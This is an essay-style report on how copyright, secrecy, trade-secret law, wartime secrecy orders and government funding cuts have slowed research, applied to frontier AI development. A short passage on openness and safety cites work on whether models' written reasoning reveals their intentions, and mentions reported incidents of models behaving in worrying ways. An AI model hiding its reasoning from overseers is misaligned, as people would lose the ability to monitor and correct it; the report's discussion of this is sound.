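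Two studies suggest that copyright restrictions discourage some academic research. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé found that data mining made up a smaller share of academic research in countries where researchers needed the copyright owner's consent. Among those countries, the share was lower where the rule of law was stronger, as one would expect if researchers were avoiding work that courts might punish. Michael Palmedo found that researchers published more in the years after their countries adopted broader copyright exceptions for research, particularly in poorer countries. But governments that adopt such exceptions may also support research in other ways, and a country's share of data-mining research can fall because the work has moved abroad.

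### Who can afford to comply

Copyright rules are likely to hurt small AI developers most. The Justice Department warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences. The Wikimedia Foundation, which takes neither side in the New York case, expects that many open-source developers could not afford them. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that private deals will concentrate both the AI and publishing markets unless every developer can get access on equal terms.

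A fixed cost of $200 million for licences and lawyers would be about 0.1 per cent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, but two thirds of a startup's $300 million budget. ROSS shut down in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled against it, and blamed the cost of Thomson Reuters' lawsuit.

Driving out small developers would do little to delay frontier AI, but it would reduce competition for the large ones and leave outside researchers with fewer open-weight models to study. The Wikimedia Foundation also warns against a blanket copyright exception for developers, because publishers might respond by putting more text behind paywalls. Large developers could pay for access to that text too.

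## Secret research compared with open research

A researcher can read a patent without a licence to use the invention, but has to rediscover whatever a rival keeps secret. Secrecy gives a company a reason to do more research, because it can earn more from results it hides. But it also slows research, because rivals cannot build on those results and waste effort repeating the same work, including experiments that have already failed.

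Suppose that a problem has 20 possible solutions, that only one of them works, and that four laboratories can each test one a month. If the laboratories share their results and never repeat a test, they find the answer in three months on average. If they work in secret and each tests the possibilities in a random order, one of them finds it in about four and a half months on average. Seven secret laboratories would be about as fast as four open ones, so in this example secrecy would have to raise research effort by 75 per cent to match the speed of open research. The laboratories would duplicate more work if they all tried the same promising ideas first, and less if they heard rumours about what had failed.

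### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress gave the US patent office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that the office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, about one for every 25 applications. Inventors who received an order could not disclose the invention, obtain the patent or appeal, and from 1941 they risked two years in prison if they disobeyed. They could only offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

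Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war, based on the share of their wartime applications that the patent office had made secret. Companies with a larger share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mainly from small companies and companies without war research contracts. Some of them may have kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, because large companies could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet they reacted less.

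The mass lifting of the orders also let Gross measure the effect of secrecy on later inventors. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so he compared each year's secret patents with others from the same field and year, and tracked how the difference changed as secrecy became shorter. Among companies without war contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to receive any later citation. He found no such pattern for applications that officials had examined but left public.

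Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on research by a few years but not prevented it.

Wartime secrecy orders mostly kept inventions secret. Gross traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. In a large collection of scanned books, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents until 1945, when use of the words from secret patents suddenly rose. The chemical company DuPont, which received more secrecy orders than any other firm, listed almost no products with words from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues.

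These secrecy orders took away the inventor's reward as well as other people's access to the inventions, so they are poor evidence about companies that choose secrecy because it is profitable. They do show that a government can hide thousands of inventions for several years, at least during a war and before the internet.

### Secrecy orders today

Congress made the power to issue secrecy orders permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. An order now lasts a year, but the requesting agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor can appeal. The patent office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that some orders only prevent unlawful exports of technical data, while others require the invention to be handled like any classified document.

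The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The patent office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020, but this is still far below the wartime rate. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued about one order for every 5,000 applications, roughly 1/200 of the rate in the 1940s.

The Act also applies only to inventions for which somebody seeks a patent, so an AI company can avoid it by not applying. American officials worried in 1945 that peacetime secrecy orders would lead inventors to hide their work and would slow progress. The orders might have more effect in nanotechnology, where, according to research that Gross cites, inventors use patents to learn about earlier work.

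Congress went further with nuclear weapons. The statute in govinfo's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* forbids patents on inventions useful only in such weapons, and it revoked existing patents in return for compensation. The ban probably did little to slow weapons research, since the government paid for it and was the only lawful customer.

### Losing and gaining access

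The First World War cut scientists off from one another for reasons unrelated to profit, which makes it a good test of the effect of lost access by itself. Journals arrived late, conferences excluded scientists from enemy countries, and the Allies continued to boycott German and Austrian scientists after the war. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably didn't know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite it.

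Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on leading research from home, such as American biology. American biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to that of American biologists. Scientists who lost access also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

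Access to the very best research mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. Output fell by five to fifteen times as many papers among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half. The main results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. But the 30 per cent loss applies only to fields that depended on the enemy's research, so science as a whole must have slowed by less.

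DuPont had patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. One makes the animals prone to cancer, and the other lets scientists switch off a gene in chosen tissues. American academics who wanted such mice needed an expensive licence and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 DuPont signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, that reduced these requirements to a one-page form and a small fee.

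*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared DuPont-method mice with "knock-out" mice, which scientists make by a different method that the agreements did not cover. The researchers linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them, then followed the later papers that cited those (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016). After the agreements, many researchers and institutions began using DuPont-method mice for the first time, and research on them spread to new topics, while scientists did not create fewer new mice.

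The methods for engineering the mice were never secret, so this case shows what happens when researchers know about a tool but cannot easily get it. It provides little evidence about incentives, because academics seldom engineer mice in the hope of royalties.

### Does secrecy increase research spending?

American states strengthened their trade secret laws at different times, so economists can compare companies before and after. *Law and Innovation* (Png, 2017) found that the average company in pharmaceuticals or computers did about 3 per cent more research after its state adopted a standard trade secrets act, but found no significant change in soaps or industrial machinery. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) associates the same act with 38.6 per cent fewer patents. Companies therefore seem to have done slightly more research and kept much more of it secret.

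Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that patents on processes fell disproportionately. A company can hide how it makes something more easily than it can hide the product it sells. Methods of training AI models are processes of this kind.

Companies also protect know-how with non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that when a state made these agreements easier to enforce, companies invested more in research but produced fewer patents. They estimated that an average increase in enforceability reduced patents, weighted by citations, by 16 to 19 per cent.

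Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found a loss. Corporate patenting fell by about 14 per cent within five years of a typical tightening, and the share of inventors who changed employers fell by 31 per cent. In young fields, including many areas of software, patenting fell by 32 per cent. Process patents did not fall more than product patents, as would be expected if companies had simply moved from patents to trade secrets. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, reached a similar result for a legal doctrine that lets employers stop employees from taking new jobs in which they would inevitably reveal secrets.

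A 1999 law forced earlier disclosure by making the US patent office publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) compared American patents with the unaffected European patents on the same inventions. The law brought publication forward by about a year and a half, and the American patents then received more citations and received them sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less than before, which suggests that companies were repeating less of one another's work. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that biomedical companies also licensed inventions about ten months earlier.

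Research spending rose by 4 per cent at listed companies whose patents took one standard deviation longer to grant, which were the companies the disclosure law affected most. This suggests that disclosure did not discourage research. But these companies could still patent what they disclosed, whereas an AI company that publishes a training method usually gets no such protection.

The gain from secrecy looks small compared with the loss. Under the assumptions of the earlier ten-year example, a 3 per cent rise in effort would bring the technology forward by less than two months. A fall of only 1.5 per cent in what each unit of effort achieves would cancel that gain.

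### What AI companies publish

Technology companies used to attract academics to AI jobs partly by promising that they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*). After ChatGPT succeeded, leading companies began asking employees to keep their results secret.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced a stricter internal review by April 2025. It also began holding back strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a DeepMind researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." The head of the startup Iris.ai warned that the rules would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's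 new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The six-month delay is much shorter than those imposed by the wartime secrecy orders, but it is as long as a leading AI company's entire lead over its rivals.

Companies are also revealing less about the models they sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall could come from new questions and newly included companies, but Meta's score dropped 29 points, OpenAI's 14 and Google's 6. Developers disclosed least about training data, compute, and how people use their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced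 models had become the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

Academic AI research, by contrast, has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences for *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. The share of experimental papers with both code and data rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 64 per cent in 2024. But these figures exclude research that companies never submitted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of papers at top conferences fell after 2020, perhaps because companies had turned to quicker ways of announcing results.

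Leading companies still publish test results, safety research and some facts about their own operations. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development, and OpenAI described six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Outsiders can learn from such disclosures how fast a company is moving, without rivals learning how to catch up.

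### How secrets get out

Researchers who change jobs cannot lawfully take documents with them, but they take what they know, including which ideas failed. The data company Zeki tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Nolan reports that of those who had left DeepMind in the previous year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

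DeepMind has tried to delay its researchers' moves to other companies. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the company pays some senior researchers not to take other jobs for up to a year. By then, much of what they know about its newest models would be out of date. But California, where several leading developers are headquartered, generally does not enforce non-competes.

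Secrecy may make researchers leave. Zeki's founder links DeepMind's loss of researchers partly to its publication rules, which made it less attractive to people who wanted to do open science. If he is right, rules meant to keep results from rivals led some of the researchers who produced those results to join the rivals. Staff also told Nolan about larger pay offers and the chance to own shares before a company goes public, so the rules were at most one cause.

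Rivals can also learn from the finished product. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have shared information on stopping Chinese developers from copying their models this way, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, and the restriction also made distillation harder. The surest protection is to give outsiders no access, but that means giving up the income from selling the model.

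Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for a rival to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model and published its training method. Open-weight models have since stayed no more than months behind the best closed ones, so secrecy evidently does not keep a method exclusive for long.

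### Slower research or more concentrated research

Closed AI companies surely repeat some of one another's experiments. But each leading company is also a large research community whose members can share results with one another. Anthropic alone runs about 30,000 AI agents on research and engineering at a time, according to Scripps News. The war contractors in Gross's study were in a similar position, because they could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers. He found no detectable loss of follow-on research from the contractors' secret patents, but did find a loss from the secret inventions of companies outside that circle.

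AI progress has not visibly slowed as companies have become more secretive. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic came while disclosure was declining. But the leading companies were also spending far more on compute, so AI might have advanced even faster if they had published more.

Nobody has measured how much effort AI companies waste through secrecy. Suppose secrecy lowers what each unit of effort achieves by 10 per cent and, as in Png's study, raises effort by 3 per cent. The technology in the ten-year example would arrive about 11 months later, or about three months later if effort were doubling every year. This delay is longer than those in the earlier examples of patents and copyright fees, but it depends almost entirely on the guess of 10 per cent.

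People outside the leading companies lose more from secrecy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Albergotti that without large public computing resources, a narrow set of companies would hold insights that are hard to publish. Academics developed the ideas behind neural networks over decades, before companies had much interest in them. Shutting academics out could delay the whole field if the next important idea would have come from a university, but if it comes from the leading companies, secrecy would mainly affect who benefits.

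### Openness and safety research

For people who fear AI, a delay is useful only if it slows safety research less than capabilities research. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away and the research needed to control it will take 11 years. If secrecy slows both by 10 per cent, they will take 11.1 and 12.2 years, and the dangerous period before the safety research is ready will grow from 12 months to about 13. If secrecy slows only capabilities research, the safety research will finish about a month before dangerous AI arrives.

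This is an argument for publishing safety research while keeping other methods secret, which companies already do to some extent. NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* describes a paper by 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked developers to study how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it will do, because future models might no longer reason in a form people can follow. In Grace's model, one side's safety work helps the other, but that can hardly happen if neither side publishes it.

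But commercial secrecy also hides information about risks. The papers DeepMind held back included some that showed weaknesses in Google's and OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to give its latest model to a British government institute for safety testing, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

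Outside evaluators who get access may not be free to publish what they find. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI want some control over evaluators' reports because they fear these could expose trade secrets. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of one report on an incident involving AI agents, although the researchers said their main conclusions remained. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed a letter asking for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models, and protection from retaliation by the companies.

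Safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and the same technique helped turn GPT-3 into the much more useful ChatGPT. Publishing reports of failures and dangerous behaviour carries less of this risk than publishing new training methods, because a rival can learn what went wrong without learning how to build a stronger model.

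## Cuts and bans in government research funding

Secrecy limits who can use a result, whereas a funding cut can prevent the research if nobody else pays for it. Governments can make a general cut, which lets researchers decide which projects to drop, or ban funding for only one line of work. A ban does less damage to other science, but it also makes it obvious to other funders where their money would make the most difference.

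### General cuts

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues linked grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017 to patents, publications and tax records. They found 61 narrow federal research programmes whose funding fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 people who had received most of their funding from these programmes with 16,700 who had relied on programmes without such a fall. Funding usually returned to its old level within three years, so the cuts probably had more to do with politics than with a shortage of promising research.

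The affected researchers published about 15 per cent fewer papers, with the losses mainly in basic research and frequently cited work. Their chance of working at a newly founded technology company, which Babina and colleagues use as a measure of founding one, fell by about 80 per cent relative to the average. Their chance of patenting roughly doubled. Both events are rare, at about 0.23 per cent a year, so among 1,000 researchers a cut meant about two fewer company founders and two more inventors each year.

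Babina and colleagues think the extra patents came from a change in the source of funding. Total funding for the researchers they studied fell by only 14 per cent, partly because private funding rose by 29 per cent in fields that received any. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start companies with them, while companies claim broad rights to the results in their contracts. More than 40 per cent of the patents that went to companies went to the company that had funded the research. Private funding can therefore keep a laboratory open but make its results less useful to others.

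The publication figures cover only biomedical journals. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss to science as a whole, because agencies sometimes cut one programme after Congress has reserved part of their budget for another. Some of the money that was cut may have gone to researchers in the comparison group.

A much larger cut came in the 1970s. The US Department of Defense had been one of the biggest funders of university research since 1945, and the most important one in engineering and the physical sciences. By the mid-1970s, political pressure had cut this funding by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had Defense Department funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities,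 and many went into industry.

Some of those who left became more likely to patent. But in the technologies that had depended on Pentagon money, innovation based on science seems to have fallen overall, and the American lead shrank. Other countries may have done some of the lost work. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then went into a long decline, so the cuts might have looked beneficial after a few years. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* describes how the Pentagon, worried about losing control over long-term research, later began rebuilding its ties with universities.

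Public money also affects how much companies invent. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues showed this in 2019 using quirks in how the NIH ranks applications, which give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Each extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. A government that stops funding one subject will therefore lose some progress in others, and may not stop all progress in the subject it cut.

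Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the whole American economy, using the history of budget decisions since the Second World War to find large changes in research funding that were unrelated to the state of the economy. After Congress raised spending on non-defence research, productivity in the business sector barely changed for several years, then rose for the rest of the 15 years they followed. They estimated a rate of return of 140 to 210 per cent. Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020) describes an earlier study by Gross and Sampat that also examined slow returns, tracing the effects of more than 2,200 wartime research contracts over the following decades.

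These estimates average over everything from cancer research to space flight, and productivity is a poor guide to when any one technology will arrive. But the lag matters to anyone who hopes to gain time by cutting a research budget, because much of the effect would not appear for about a decade.

### The AI winters

AI research has twice lost much of its government funding, in periods that researchers call AI winters. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, paid for much of the early American work and gave the leading laboratories great freedom. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct link to a military function, and the agency became much stricter about what it funded. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill told the government's research council in 1973 that AI had delivered little of what its researchers had promised. Most British universities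 then lost their AI funding.

Lighthill's main scientific objection was that AI programs solved toy problems by searching through possibilities, which multiply too fast for this to work in real problems. A program that chooses among ten moves at each step has to consider 100 sequences of two moves, but ten billion sequences of ten.

Government funding for AI returned in the 1980s. Japan began a ten-year national project in 1982, and DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme. Companies bought expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. But these systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. Sales of the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI funding again.

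A lack of money was probably not the main cause of AI's slow progress, because the well-funded projects of the 1980s also missed their goals. The methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power than anyone had then. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising photographs in 2012 helped start the present boom, took roughly 5 × 10^17 calculations to train. Two graphics cards made for video games did this in under a week. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, would have needed about a century at full speed, and the fastest Cray of 1988 would have needed about six years. AlexNet also learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which researchers had gathered from the internet.

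The cuts did some harm. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three designers, struggled to find work on neural networks in Britain after his doctorate and moved to California, where he helped develop the training method that AlexNet later used. But his case also shows that research can continue elsewhere. Similarly, after DARPA ended its speech recognition programme in 1976, IBM continued its own and developed the statistical methods that became standard.

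The AI winters probably delayed today's AI by much less time than they lasted. With steadier funding, researchers might have found better training methods some years earlier, but they would still have had to wait for the hardware, which improved because people were buying computers for other purposes. A similar loss of funding would do more damage now, because the methods work and developers can improve their models by buying more computing power. However, governments no longer provide most of the funding.

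### The stem cell restriction of 2001

The best-studied funding ban concerned human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtained them by destroying embryos a few days old. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. The Clinton administration decided that federal money could still pay for research on cells that others had already extracted, and in August 2000 the NIH invited applications. George W. Bush became president before the agency had made any grants, and his administration put the applications on hold.

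On 9 August 2001 Bush announced a compromise under which federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory), but not for making or studying new ones. The policy did not restrict private, state or local money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that few of the older lines were useful for treatments, because most were contaminated by the mouse cells on which researchers grew them. Scientists with federal grants could work on newer lines with private money, but only in a physically and organisationally separate laboratory.

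Bush was thus the first president to fund this research, but scientists had expected much more. Furman and colleagues tried to measure the shortfall. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted how many papers from the United States and from elsewhere cited them each year. They did the same for about 50 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but Bush's policy applied only to stem cells, so RNA interference served as the comparison group.

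Overall, American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. It was about 51 per cent below in 2001, 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent below from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant.

The August announcement cannot explain the fall in 2001, because research takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the presidential election. No laboratory had yet received a federal grant for this work, so if this explanation is right, scientists held back because they no longer expected federal money.

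The recovery was uneven. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities had almost caught up by the end of the period, but those at other institutions had not. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Less famous universities depended more on federal money and found it harder to attract donors. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments later helped, but the first state research grants, from New Jersey, came only in December 2005, when the recovery was already under way.

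In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched a large database for papers about human embryonic stem cells, found 1,847 published up to 2010, and recorded where the authors worked. The American share was 34 per cent, the same as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem cell research.

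The study did find that the work had moved between states. Output rose quickly in the five states that began funding it in 2005 or 2006, but fell after about 2007 in those that never did. California alone accounted for 30 per cent of American papers. American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

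### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree more about what happened than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also saw American research lag in the early 2000s, but they judged the decade as a whole, and the field was tiny at first. They found only 42 papers from the five years after Thomson's discovery. Suppose a country would have published 10 papers a year for three years and then 100 a year for six. If a ban halves its output in the first three years, a year-by-year comparison shows a 50 per cent loss in those years, but over all nine years the country loses only 15 of 630 papers, or about 2 per cent.

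The researchers also counted different things. The 16 papers that Furman and colleagues followed together received about 500 citations a year. That was far more than the number of experiments on human embryonic stem cells at the time, so many of the citations must have come from work on related subjects. Their method can also miss research that does not build on those papers. Vakili and colleagues could count such research, but they gave full credit to every country with an author on a paper. If an American scientist moved most of a project to a partner's laboratory in Israel, the paper still counted fully as American.

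Furman and colleagues therefore better describe how much the policy hurt American scientists at first, while Vakili and colleagues better describe how little it affected the field's total output by 2010. Neither study measured how long the policy delayed any discovery, but even the larger estimates of lost research imply only a modest delay. The field would have been about six months behind by the end of 2007 if the United States would otherwise have done 34 per cent of the world's research, it lost as much each year as Furman and colleagues estimated, and nobody abroad replaced any of it. If others replaced half of the loss, the delay would have been about three months. Both figures assume, as in the earlier examples, that progress varies with the square root of effort.

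Other countries would probably take up some of the research that one country restricts. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which researchers said that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. They also cite Moon and Cho, who found that the American share fell in making new cell lines, the work that the policy targeted most directly, while countries with permissive rules did more of it. That work made up less than a tenth of the field.

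In 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan also found a way to turn ordinary cells, first from mice and then from humans, into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using embryos. Barack Obama lifted Bush's restriction in March 2009.

### The pause on virus experiments

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had public or private funding for such work to pause voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals.

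Economists do not seem to have measured how much research the pause prevented or moved abroad, and 21 projects are too few for a statistical comparison to show much. The remaining 11 projects may have lost up to three years. Other funders probably replaced less of the lost money than they did for stem cells, because companies had little to gain from this research and donors were not competing to fund it. The pause also affected foreign laboratories that relied on American grants, but other governments could still pay for the same experiments. The exemptions show how hard it is to define a dangerous experiment without also stopping research that public health officials want. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered another suspension of funding for this type of dangerous research.

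A funding ban therefore seems most likely to delay research when one government pays for most of it, nobody expects to profit from it soon, and few other funders want to replace the lost money.

### American science budgets since 2025

The Trump administration has cancelled grants on particular subjects and proposed deep general cuts. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages from May 2025 in which an official connected to DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants related to misinformation to terminate. The grants came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the university research outside medicine. Brass (2026), in *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director*, estimates that the cancellations affected about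 2 per cent of awards, mostly in education and the social sciences, and that NSF restored perhaps a third of those.

Congress has so far rejected the largest general cuts. The figures below are for fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Agency and year | White House request | Decision by Congress | Money committed to projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | $6.3 billion by mid-September |
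| NIH, 2026 | 41 per cent cut | About the same as before | All of it, but late and in fewer grants |
| NSF, 2027 | $4.0 billion, plus $0.9 billion for a ship | Undecided | None yet under a full-year budget |
| NIH, 2027 | 12.8 per cent cut | Undecided | None yet under a full-year budget |

NSF's 2026 budget was only about 1 per cent below the previous year's, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). But laboratories can't spend that money until the agency awards them grants. Quinn (2026) reports in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had awarded 6,200 grants by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that.

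*美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, gives two main reasons why the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded its fewest new grants in 40 years. NSF had put $1 billion into a central account that its ordinary programmes could not use, mostly for a new initiative in fields such as advanced materials and AI. It had also begun paying for most new grants in full at the start, instead of year by year, so the same budget covered fewer of them. That change makes the loss look larger than it is, because grants already paid in full will not use any of next year's budget.

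The NIH was also slow, running about six weeks behind its usual pace in both years, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). It committed all its money before each year ended, as AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) confirms, but it made fewer awards. Some laboratories had already abandoned experiments that could not wait. If Congress had accepted the 41 per cent cut, Azoulay's estimate implies that companies would eventually have missed out on more than 4,000 patents for each year the cut lasted. That estimate is based on small differences in funding, however, and may not hold for such a large cut.

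Computer science has lost money even without a cut in NSF's total research budget. According to Widder (2026) in *IMHO*, Congress gave NSF exactly the same amount for research in 2026 as in 2024, but the six traditional research directorates, including the one for computing, together lost 16 per cent. The newer directorate for technology and partnerships with industry gained 46 per cent. Congress had said that no directorate should fall by more than 5 per cent, but all six fell by more than that. The computing directorate provides nearly 80 per cent of federal support for basic computer science at universities, according to the Computing Research Association's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*.

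For 2027, the White House wants to cut the budget of NSF's computing directorate to $346 million, from $933 million in 2025. Under the proposed budget, NSF expects to support 13,000 graduate students across all subjects, down from 40,200, and to fund 7 per cent of research proposals, down from 18 per cent. Spending on AI across the whole agency would fall by about a third, from $965 million to $655 million, while spending on nanotechnology would fall by two-thirds.

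Congress will probably soften these cuts again. A House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for NSF, 20 per cent less than in 2026, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI and quantum computing among the research the committee wants to support. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) puts the proposed NIH cut at nearly $6 billion. None of these amounts is final. The government is running on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

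### What the cuts could do to frontier AI

The cuts have little direct effect on frontier AI. NSF's 2025 spending on AI was about 0.13 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. NSF is also starting new AI projects, including a $100 million programme that will give researchers and students more access to advanced computing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*. Cuts in public funding could still affect frontier AI by reducing the supply of trained researchers or basic ideas.

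An American doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years, so a student who could not start in 2026 would have graduated in about 2032. Suppose that the United States does half the world's research and that, from the fifth year of the earlier ten-year example, it has 10 per cent fewer AI researchers than it otherwise would, with nobody replacing them. The technology would arrive about seven weeks later, or about three weeks later if total effort were doubling every year. The delay could be smaller still if AI systems such as Claude do much of the research by then.

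At first, the cuts might speed up frontier AI. After the Pentagon cuts of the 1970s, many young scientists left universities for industry. AI researchers who lose their grants today can often move to companies that pay far more and have much more computing power. The companies would gain staff immediately, but universities would lose teachers as well as research, which would worsen the later shortage of graduates.

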